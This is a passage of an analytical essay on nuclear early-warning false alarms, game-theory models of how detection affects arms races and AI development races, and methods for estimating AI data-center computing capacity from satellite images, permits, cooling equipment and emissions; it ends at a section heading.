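On November 9, 1979, someone at the American warning center in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a massive Soviet attack. Missile crews received the warning and strapped themselves into their chairs. Officials followed standard procedure and checked the raw data from the warning satellites, which had worked properly throughout and showed no launches.

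On June 3, 1980, a faulty computer chip at the same center caused false reports of incoming missiles, and the number of missiles kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. The reports did not fit a coherent attack, and officers found that none of the satellites or radars had detected anything. The center constantly sent out test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip had changed some of the zeros to twos.

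On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite falsely reported one missile launch from the United States and then others, up to five in all. The sun, the satellite and an American missile field in Montana were almost exactly in line, and Forden and colleagues think that high clouds reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's detectors. The shallow viewing angle, which was supposed to reduce false alarms, had made this reflection possible. American engineers had met a similar problem in the 1960s, when sunlit clouds often triggered false launch reports from the Midas early-warning satellites.

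Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that checked the satellites' reports, had to judge whether the attack was real before radar could show it. Radar would have detected real missiles only about 15 minutes before impact. He expected an American first strike to be massive and reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles, so he did not confirm the attack. The Soviet Union had added the satellites to its warning system only that year. Petrov believed that investigators later tried to blame him to avoid admitting that the equipment was flawed.

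On January 25, 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket rising off Norway. It had been launched to study the northern lights, but its speed, altitude and the parts it dropped resembled those of an American Trident submarine missile. Although it was flying away from Russia, it crossed the path that missiles from the main American silo fields would take to Moscow, and a nuclear explosion there could have blinded Russian radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

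The alarm went as far as President Yeltsin. Russian satellites could observe the American missile fields, and Forden and colleagues infer that the absence of launches there reassured Moscow. The satellites could not rule out a submarine attack, which may be why the Russians reportedly followed the rocket for about 10 minutes before ending the alert. According to *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* (Podvig, 2005), the Russian military said the episode proved that its safeguards worked. The military did stop the alarm, but a government already expecting an attack might have found the same evidence less reassuring.

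In 1979, 1980 and probably 1995, officers used data from another part of the system to show that there was no attack, which is a good argument for independent sensors. In 1983, however, the alarm came from a sensor that the Soviet Union had added to gain time. The four harmless outcomes also do not prove that the danger was small. If each alarm had carried a one-in-ten chance of a launch, there would still have been a 66% chance that none of them led to one.

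### The dispute over Russia's failing system

By 2000, Russia's warning system was in poor condition. Russia had lost an important radar in Latvia because of the Soviet Union's breakup, and the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that Russian satellites could watch the American missile fields for no more than 17 hours a day. Forden and colleagues, including the MIT physicist Theodore Postol, argued that these gaps made a mistaken launch more likely. If another rocket resembled a Trident, Russian leaders might not have the satellite data that seemed to have reassured them in 1995.

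There were many proposals for reducing the danger. The United States could send Russia filtered data from American satellites for about $5 million over five years. It could pay about $200 million to launch seven warning satellites that Russia had built but left on the ground, or help build radars to close the gaps facing the Atlantic and Pacific. Cameras beside missile silos in both countries would be cheap, but they would not cover submarines. Forden and colleagues also suggested that the United States could keep its newer, more accurate Trident missiles off submarines in the Pacific.

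Podvig was one of the three authors in 2000, but by 2006 he thought that repairing the system could make an accident more likely. Russia's system had decayed slowly, and its officers knew not to trust it. A sudden improvement might lead them to trust it too much. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* makes a similar point about a period when Russia had three of the ten working satellites it needed. Losing early warning would be very dangerous if it happened suddenly or if leaders discovered it during an attack, but Russia's decline had been gradual and well understood.

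Reducing false alarms does not necessarily reduce mistaken launches, because leaders may trust the remaining alarms more. Suppose an early-warning system produces 10 serious false alarms in a century, and leaders have a 1% chance of launching in response to each. The expected number of mistaken launches is 0.1. If a repair halves the alarms to 5, but leaders' greater trust raises the chance of launching to 4%, the expected number rises to 0.2. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

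Forden and colleagues expected better warning systems to make leaders less likely to believe a false alarm, because they could check one sensor against another. That is plausible if the false alarm comes from an old radar and the new satellite works, but if it comes from the new satellite, as in 1983, the satellite's owner may trust it too much. Podvig worried that American operators, too, might not question a system they considered highly reliable, although American officers did question theirs in 1979 and 1980.

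Podvig's case is strongest in peacetime, when he thinks Russia did not rely on launching on warning anyway. He concedes that Russia might do so in a crisis, when its leaders would also most need to know that no missiles were coming. He answers that governments may be more willing to start a crisis if they trust their warning systems to keep it under control. This is possible, but leaders usually have larger reasons for entering a crisis, and the benefit of being able to dismiss a false alarm seems more certain.

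Podvig proposed taking nuclear missiles off alert so that nobody could launch them quickly. Most such proposals called for inspections to prove that each side had complied, but Podvig wanted it done in secret. If each country could see the other's missiles returning to alert, both might race to restore theirs in a crisis. Secrecy would also keep an attacker from knowing when the other side was unprepared, so it would have to assume the other side was ready. Taking a missile off alert prevents it from starting an accidental war whether or not inspectors have checked it, but with secrecy neither side is reassured by the other's restraint.

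### The joint center that never opened

At a summit in September 1998, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share early-warning information. In June 2000, Clinton and Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's successor, signed a plan for a joint data exchange center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would compare their countries' warning data in the same room. The two militaries had already tried a similar arrangement over the New Year's weekend of 2000, when they feared that computers would fail as the date changed.

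The arrangement would have been most useful during an alarm like the one in 1995, but it was unclear whether Russian officers would believe American data when they suspected an American attack. Forden and colleagues report that some Russians also thought the United States wanted to study their system's weaknesses without fixing them. The United States had offered to help with two radars, but both faced south, away from the most dangerous gaps.

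Podvig feared that sharing early-warning data could itself cause confusion. If Russian sensors detected a launch and the American display showed nothing, officers would have to work out whether the Russian equipment was wrong or the Americans were hiding an attack. They could do that on an ordinary day, but perhaps not in a crisis.

Podvig wrote in 2006 that the agreement had not been put into practice. The governments could not settle issues such as taxes and legal liability, and the center never opened. Russia later rebuilt much of its warning system itself, with new radars on its own territory and new satellites from 2015 onward. This gave its officers more time to learn the equipment's faults than a quick foreign-funded repair would have, but it did not give them regular contact with their American counterparts. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, warned that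 distrust and misunderstanding between Russia and the West were increasing the risk of accidental conflict, and his concerns included the lack of contact between the two militaries.

### China's early warning

China is now building its own warning system, and Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping. The US Defense Department's annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, describes infrared satellites that can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and warn a command center within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably confirm the warning. The Pentagon says that China is developing an "early warning counterstrike" capability, similar to launch on warning, and has probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with missiles.

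Those silos help explain why China would want to be able to launch on warning. Researchers found the silo fields in commercial satellite images in 2021, so an attacker knows where to aim. For decades China relied on a small force that was meant to survive an attack and then retaliate, and it still promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Launching on warning would be consistent with that promise only if the warning were correct, so China would break it by accident if it launched on a false alarm.

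A better Chinese warning system would make detection between China and the United States more equal, and it might reassure Beijing during a crisis by showing that no missiles were coming. But it would also give China, like the United States, the means to launch on a mistaken warning. RAND similarly says that a false alarm could lead the United States or Russia to launch, and notes that analysts generally assume the risk of nuclear use grows when tensions are high. Washington and Beijing have no joint warning center, and China's officers have had much less time than the Americans or Russians to learn how their satellites go wrong.

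## When does knowing more about a rival lower the risk, in theory?

A government's existing beliefs about its rival partly determine whether it would fire on a mistaken warning. Game theorists study such decisions by giving each side a payoff for every outcome and working out what each would choose, given what it expects the other to do. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither side could gain by changing only its own choice. Because the payoffs are invented, these models can't be used to estimate how likely a war is, but they can show when more information calms rivals and when it alarms them.

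### Fear of the other side's fear

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other thinks the same of him. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

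Two governments in a crisis can be in a similar position. Each can wait or strike. These are one government's payoffs, and its rival's are the same with the roles reversed:

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Government waits | 10 | −20 |
| Government strikes | 6 | −8 |

Peace is the best outcome for both. But if the rival is going to strike anyway, the government loses 20 by waiting and only 8 by striking too. Let *p* be the chance that the rival strikes. On average, waiting is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*, and striking is worth 6(1 − *p*) − 8*p*, or 6 − 14*p*. The government therefore prefers to strike once *p* is above 25%. More generally, the threshold is

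*a* / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is what the government loses by attacking a rival that would have waited (here 4), and *b* is what it saves by attacking one that would have struck (here 12).

It is an equilibrium for both governments to wait, and also for both to strike. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

A second-strike force, such as well-hidden missile submarines, makes *b* smaller. Reducing *b* from 12 to 1 raises the threshold from 25% to 80%. Sensors that can find the submarines lower the threshold again, even if neither government becomes more suspicious.

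### How a better sensor changes beliefs

Suppose the government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is preparing to attack. That is below the threshold, so it waits. It then acquires a sensor that looks for such preparations. The formula for flagged data centers also gives the chance that an alarm from this sensor is right:

| Sensor | Share of real preparations caught | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is right | Response to an alarm | Chance of attacking a peaceful rival |
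|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Poor | 60% | 30% | 18% | Wait | 0 |
| Middling | 90% | 10% | 50% | Strike | 9% |
| Good | 90% | 1% | 91% | Strike | 0.9% |

The poor sensor does no harm because the government has no reason to act on it. The middling one is good enough to act on but still wrong half the time. A real government would presumably want to be far surer than 25% before starting a nuclear war. But whatever its threshold, the sensors most likely to cause a mistaken attack are those whose alarms barely meet it.

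The same middling sensor helps a more frightened government. If the government initially sees a 40% chance of attack, it will strike without a sensor, and there is a 60% chance that the rival it strikes was peaceful. With the sensor, it can wait when there is no alarm, because silence lowers its estimate to about 7%. The chance that it attacks a peaceful rival falls from 60% to 6%.

The rival also has to consider what the government's sensor might lead it to do. Say the rival puts the chance of a planned attack at 17%, and has the same threshold of 25%. It then learns that the government's sensor gives a false alarm one time in ten and that the government would act on it. Its estimate of the danger rises to

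17% + (83% × 10%) ≈ 25.3%,

which is just enough to make it strike first. Neither government planned a war, and no false alarm has occurred. Giving the rival an equally good sensor would not remove this fear, because the problem is the error rate of the government's sensor.

### When defense looks like attack

These calculations assume that peaceful governments seldom do what the sensor is designed to detect. The American political scientist Robert Jervis examined cases in which they often do. His 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* is about situations in which a state that tries to make itself safer makes others less safe. Jervis argued that this dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending or when other states can't distinguish preparations for one from preparations for the other, and that it is most dangerous when both are true.

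Dispersing nuclear missiles is ambiguous in this way. If aggressors and frightened defenders would both disperse their missiles 90% of the time, seeing the dispersal should not change a rival's estimate of the danger, however good its satellites are. If aggressors would still disperse theirs 90% of the time but only 10% of peaceful governments would, detecting a dispersal should raise an estimate of the danger from 10% to 50%.

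Jervis expected benefits when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Peaceful states can recognize each other by what they buy, and an aggressor gives warning when it acquires the forces it needs to attack. Governments can also agree to ban offensive weapons and keep the rest. Fixed fortifications are a simple example of a defensive preparation because they can't cross a border, whereas tanks can both stop an invasion and carry one out.

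Civilian technology creates a similar ambiguity. Vaynman and Volpe observe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states don't want an arms agreement to restrict civilian uses.

### When proof of good behavior helps an attacker

A government that wants to resolve the ambiguity can let inspectors in. Governments seldom do this, even though an agreement could spare both sides the cost of an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspections good enough to prove compliance may also reveal how to attack.

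In their model, one state could secretly build weapons and another monitors it. Any agreement has to meet two requirements. The monitor must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state would not try it, and must not learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the agreement. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first requirement is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

- λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period.
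- τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.
- *S* is the most that the monitor can offer as a reward for compliance, which the cheater loses when the effort comes to light.
- *G* is what the cheater gains if it gets the weapons, compared with being caught and punished.
- *k* is the cost of the effort.

The left side is the expected penalty for cheating. It includes λ because a successful effort also becomes known. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

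With λ at 10%, *S* at 10, *G* at 60 and *k* at 1, the temptation is 5 and the penalty is 1 + 9τ, so the monitor must have at least a 44% chance of detecting cheating. Suppose the monitor would prefer to attack if inspections were thorough enough to raise this chance above 60%. Inspections that give it a chance between 44% and 60% can then support an agreement. But if the state could build the weapons a little faster, with λ at 15%, the monitor would need a 76% chance of detection, which is above the 60% limit, so no level of inspection would satisfy both sides.

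Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing useful to an attacker, some level of monitoring would always support an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. How much inspections reveal to an attacker depends on which other secrets lie near what inspectors need to see. Plants that make the explosive material for nuclear weapons are typically large and few, but turning that material into bombs takes little space and could happen at many military bases. Banning that step would require inspectors to visit places full of other secrets.

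Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to make sure Germany stayed weaker. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which governments could count through espionage. During the Cold War, too, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help. The 1972 agreements, for example, relied on satellites. The superpowers accepted inspections in the rare cases when they thought inspectors would learn little beyond whether they were complying.

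Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, even though it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs by 1996. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Iraq's belief that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States also had reason to distrust Iraq, which had hidden weapons programs before and planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

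The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over two centuries. Other obstacles were also present, so the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that arming. The model also assumes that monitoring can miss cheating but never produces a false alarm, whereas a real false alarm might end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

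In a technology race, the danger may come from the technology itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The disaster in this model is an accident with the winner's AI, not an armed clash between the teams.

Their model has four main variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
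- *c* is a team's capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. If μ is large, skill mostly decides the race. If it is small, cutting corners does.
- *s* is the safety level that a team chooses, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- *e* is enmity, also from 0 to 1. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At the maximum, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

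The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level. By giving up a small amount of safety, *x*, a team raises its chance of winning by *x*/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But the team was going to win one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *x*. The gain and the loss balance when

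*s* = μ / *en*,

or at complete safety if this is more than 1.

A team that knows only its own capability chooses

*s* = *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams are more careful because they expect to win without taking risks.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader only has to worry about the team in second place. If the leader is ahead by Δ in capability and sets its safety level at *s*, the second team can win only by setting its own level below *s* − Δ, which would give it a payoff of at most *s* − Δ. Losing gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader if *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is greater than *e*.

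Knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous when two teams are close and less dangerous when they are far apart. For example, with maximum enmity and μ = 2, a leader with a capability of 1.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8 if it knows only its own capability, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If both teams know each other's capabilities and the rival's is 1.4, the lead is only 0.2, so the leader lowers its safety level to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the rival's capability is instead 0.4, the leader can choose complete safety.

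Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity and range of capability | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first two rows, knowing the rival's capability raises the danger. If teams know only their own capability, the winner takes risks only when both teams are weak. If they also know their rival's, the winner takes risks whenever the two teams are close in capability, which happens more often. Doubling μ makes it about half as likely that the teams are close, but only a quarter as likely that both are weak.

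The last row has the opposite result. A team that knows only its own capability would need a capability of 1.5 to choose complete safety, but no team has more than 0.5. A team that knows it has a clear lead can be more careful.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the danger increases as teams know more, but they acknowledge this exception later in the paper. The safest column is of little practical use because a government cannot make its rival forget the rival's own capability. Spying on a rival therefore moves the race from the second column toward the third. The model does not cover one-sided detection, in which one team knows both capabilities and the other knows only its own.

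### What changes when luck matters

In that race the higher score always wins, so even a tiny lead is decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep most of the model but allow for luck. With two states, the chance that the one with the higher score wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *d* is its lead in score and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, it wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 73% when *m* is 5 and 98% when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the race becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues described.

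Luck matters most when the states know that they are close. Their payoffs imply that two tied states will each choose a safety level of 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1. If enmity (*e*) is 0.9, the chance of disaster is 89% when *m* is 20 and 56% when *m* is 5. When *m* is 2, they choose complete safety, because cutting corners improves their chances of winning too little to be worth the risk.

Disclosure can also discourage a weak state that would otherwise cut corners in the hope that the race is close. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disclosure lowers the risk if *m* is below about 6 and raises it if *m* is higher. When *m* is 6, a state in an even race could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 77% by giving up a fifth of its possible precautions. As *m* approaches zero, disclosure stops affecting the risk because neither state cuts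 corners.

Decisiveness may rise as research matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much closer to a bomb an extra year of work would bring them. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for American scientists to forecast when they would finish. If this pattern is general, disclosure should be safest early in a race and most dangerous near the end, but a government would have to judge how far the race has progressed.

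The historical evidence for the model is weaker than the mathematics. Emery-Xu and colleagues trace the American missile buildup to overestimates of Soviet forces, which satellites later corrected, and argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented it. But by their figures, the United States had only 40 long-range missiles in 1961, when it learned it was ahead, and more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the buildup came after the correction. Their example of disclosure between close rivals is the launch of Sputnik, which led the United States to speed up its own satellite program. This fits the model better, though it isn't the kind of shared disaster the model describes.

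A state also may not relax when it learns it is far behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, supports the expectation that it will relax when the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that fear of falling behind encouraged risky choices. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, more profitable kind that gradually increased their own risk, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. Each player's risk affected only that player, so the experiment does not test how people behave when one team's mistake would harm everyone.

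### What if rivals can respond to what they see?

In both race models, each side chooses its safety level once. A real competitor can slow down, watch whether its rival does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies this kind of race between two firms. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can avoid it by advancing together at the speed of safety research. Each is tempted to race ahead, but knows its rival will race too after noticing. If the rival notices late, the firm that raced first keeps the lead it has built.

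Using payoffs from one of their examples, and a constant risk of disaster whenever a firm is ahead of safety research, we can calculate what cheating is worth:

| Choice | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Keep pace with safety research | 0.40 |
| Race, and the rival notices at once | 0.34 |
| Race, and the rival never notices | 0.42 |

Cheating benefits the cheater only if the rival takes longer than about 0.61 units of time to notice. One unit of time is the time a racing firm takes to raise its capability by one unit, so this figure does not translate into months.

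Fast detection helps only when the risk of disaster is moderate. If the risk is low enough, a firm gains by racing even if its rival notices at once. If the risk is high enough, the firms can sustain restraint however slow detection is. In between, fast detection makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because firms that expect each other to race will still race.

The firms in this model see each other's past progress accurately, but after a delay. False alarms would cause the same problem for them as for governments that fear attack, because a firm that mistakenly thought its rival was racing would start racing too.

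Faster detection can even undermine restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop and that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. If detection is slow, a firm that trusts its rival enough may stop without waiting for proof. Faster detection makes waiting less harmful to a firm, so each may prefer to let the other stop first. When trust is moderate, improving detection can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop immediately, and restore it only once detection becomes very fast.

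### When the models favor mutual detection

The models differ most on close races. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger is greatest when two teams know they are nearly tied. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader may pause until its rival catches up so that both can then hold back together. A near tie can be useful if each side can see the other slow down and respond in time, but it is dangerous if each must commit before seeing what the other does.

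The models favor mutual detection under some conditions and not under others:

| | Detection tends to lower the risk | Detection tends to raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs beforehand | Each side already fears an attack that the other is not planning | Both are calm, and their sensors give believable false alarms |
| What the sensor detects | Activity that a peaceful rival would seldom undertake | Activity that defenders and aggressors have in common |
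| What else it reveals | Little that would help an attacker | The location of weapons that the other side needs in order to retaliate |
| State of the race | A clear lead, or a result that depends heavily on luck | A near tie in which a small advantage decides the result |
| Chance to respond | Each can answer a rival's cheating before it gains a lasting lead | Each must choose before it can see what the other has done |

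A single sensor can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A sensor that tells two rivals they are nearly level might also let each see, soon enough to matter, that the other has slowed down. It would reduce the danger only if they could agree to slow down before either decided to rush to finish first.

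## What does a large AI training run reveal to an outside observer?

In several of the race models, each side can observe its rival's capability or speed. Outsiders cannot observe an AI model's progress this way, but they can observe the buildings, cooling equipment and electricity supply that its training needs. All of these are smaller when a run uses fewer chips, so an observer has to know roughly how many chips a run requires.

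### From FLOP to megawatts

Consider a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's. On paper, an H100 chip can perform almost 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, the usual basis on which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compares chips. In a real training run it does much less useful work, because it often waits for data from other chips and because more precise numbers take longer to process. A reasonable assumption is 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about a fifth of the maximum. The length of the run is then

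days = total FLOP / (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400),

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. With 100,000 chips, the run takes about 145 days.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, because its other server parts and cooling also use power. That makes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, or 140 megawatts (MW) for 100,000 chips. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Colossus, xAI's older data center in Memphis, Tennessee, has 200,000 chips and an expected capacity of 300 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. So 130 to 150 MW is a fair range for the cluster in the example.

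| Number of H100 chips | Time to finish the run | Power draw |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days | 140 MW |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 14 MW |
| 1,000 | 40 years | 1.4 MW |
| 100 | 400 years | 0.14 MW |

The run uses the same total energy in every row, nearly 500 gigawatt-hours. A developer could make it less conspicuous by using fewer chips for longer, but with 10,000 chips the model would be years out of date by the time it finished training. To keep up with rivals, a developer therefore needs tens of thousands of chips for a run of this size.

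### Construction and permits

Construction is the earliest physical sign of a large training run. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel covers ten meters, show cleared land and new roofs. The sites covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt (1,000 MW) of power. A rival can therefore learn well in advance that a developer is adding a lot of capacity.

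The Federation of American Scientists studied satellite images of two sites, Colossus and a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the company building the Ajman site, announced on April 21, 2025, that its steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations. The steel seems to have been nearly complete only in August, although Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and later said it would finish an initial phase in December 2026.

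Outside evidence of a training run helps a government check claims by a rival that it might otherwise believe. American leaders once overestimated the number of Soviet missiles until satellite photographs showed there were fewer. An exaggerated press release could similarly lead a government to overestimate a rival's computing capacity.

But the analyst already knew where to look, and the Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch or following what happens inside them once they are finished. Cars in the parking lot show that staff are present but don't show whether the computers are running. Photographs taken before the roof goes on may show where the rows of computers will stand, which helps analysts estimate their number.

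According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers usually learn of sites from company announcements, news, social media and existing databases, then look for them in satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, noticed a large area of newly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with those at a known Amazon site in Indiana.

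Permits often supply details that pictures can't. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the application lists how many there are and the capacity of each. Developers often install enough backup to run the whole site at its peak, so the generators' total capacity gives a rough estimate of the site's peak power demand. This estimate is becoming less reliable for the largest AI data centers, many of which have much less backup. Permits also describe plans, which developers may change.

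Many American local governments put permits online, but other countries may publish much less. China can therefore learn more from public records about American data centers than the United States can about Chinese ones. This is one reason detection between the two countries may be one-sided even if their satellites are equally good. Soviet intelligence benefited from American openness in a similar way in the 1950s.

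### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the site has to remove. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that this makes cooling a very useful clue to power consumption. Analysts can then relate power to computing capacity.

Epoch AI begins with a picture sharp enough to show individual fans, which takes pixels of about 30 centimeters or less. An analyst identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units, and notes the number and size of their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these measurements into the amount of heat each unit can remove. Two formulas then give the site's power:

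power for the computers = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total power = power for the computers × peak overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lights. The peak overhead covers everything at the site besides the computers. Epoch AI normally sets it at 1.2 for large cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW by standard industry conversions. If we assume a cooling overhead of 1.1 for illustration, the computers could use about 191 MW and the whole building about 230 MW.

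Most estimates are less exact than this. The same cooling unit can remove twice as much heat, or half as much, depending on how its owner operates it. Where Epoch AI could compare its model with other evidence, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. However, it had adjusted the model to fit some of that evidence, so estimates for a new site would be somewhat less accurate. A separate analysis suggests that an estimate of the computers' power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

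If Epoch AI estimates that a site's computers use 300 MW, there is roughly an 80% chance that the true figure is between 215 and 420 MW. That 205 MW range is more than the whole 100,000-chip run would need. An analyst could measure a known site about as well as the method allows and still miss enough extra capacity for a run the size of Grok 4's.

Misidentifying the cooling equipment can make the error far larger. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, although it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as computers pack more power into the same space.

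To get from power to computing capacity, the analyst also needs to know the type of chip. When nobody has disclosed it, Epoch AI assumes that the owner installed whatever it was buying about three months earlier. These are the four sites with the most power for computers, according to figures that Epoch AI published in late November 2026, with the time each would need for the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run if it did nothing else:

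| Site | Power for computers | H100-equivalents | Time to finish the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 18 days |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 13 days |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 14 days |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 19 days |

New Carlisle uses more power than Colossus 2 but has about a quarter less computing capacity, so an observer who estimated capacity from power alone would rank the two sites in the wrong order.

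The last column also shows how little warning a run might give. A rival could watch one of these sites being built for years, but its owner could then complete in less than three weeks a run that took xAI's 2025 hardware months, without changing anything outside the building. The run's power use might not stand out either. According to Epoch AI, these data centers typically average 60 to 80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

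### Substations, turbines and exhaust

A substation lowers the voltage of electricity from the grid before it reaches the site. In satellite pictures of American sites, it usually appears as a flat gray lot full of steel frames and transformers. In China and the United Arab Emirates it is often inside a building, so an analyst trained on American sites might miss it.

At the Colossus data center, the local utility had publicly marked two substations on a satellite image and listed a planned capacity of 150 MW for one of them. The Federation of American Scientists inferred another 150 MW from a third substation of about the same size, visible to the southeast. The utility's announcement supported this estimate. But a site may use less electricity than its substations could deliver, and some substations beside data centers serve other customers.

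Some developers install gas turbines instead of waiting for grid power. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at xAI's Colossus site, where the company had been offered permits for 15 temporary ones. xAI began removing the extra turbines after local residents complained. A satellite could also have counted the turbines, and a foreign rival would have to use one because it could not expect permission to fly over the site.

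Turbines also produce exhaust. Colossus 2 gets its power from a gas plant about 1.5 kilometers away, across the state line in Mississippi. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) looked for the plant's pollution using TEMPO, a NASA instrument that observes the United States every hour. Its pixels cover about 2 by 4.5 kilometers, so a single image may not show a plume. They rotated the images so that the wind always blew in the same direction, averaged two weeks of them at a time, and subtracted the pollution present before the turbines arrived.

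The plume first appeared in December 2025, soon after the turbines started operating. After February 2026, the plant emitted about 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, about 19 times the rate expected under its permit for permanent turbines. Only 14 of the 69 turbines had the equipment that removes most of these gases. Gauld and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not have detected the plant if it had emitted at the expected rate. Exhaust can therefore reveal a large data center with dirty turbines, but the owner can remove this signature by cleaning up the turbines, without shutting down the computers.

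### Electricity records and heat

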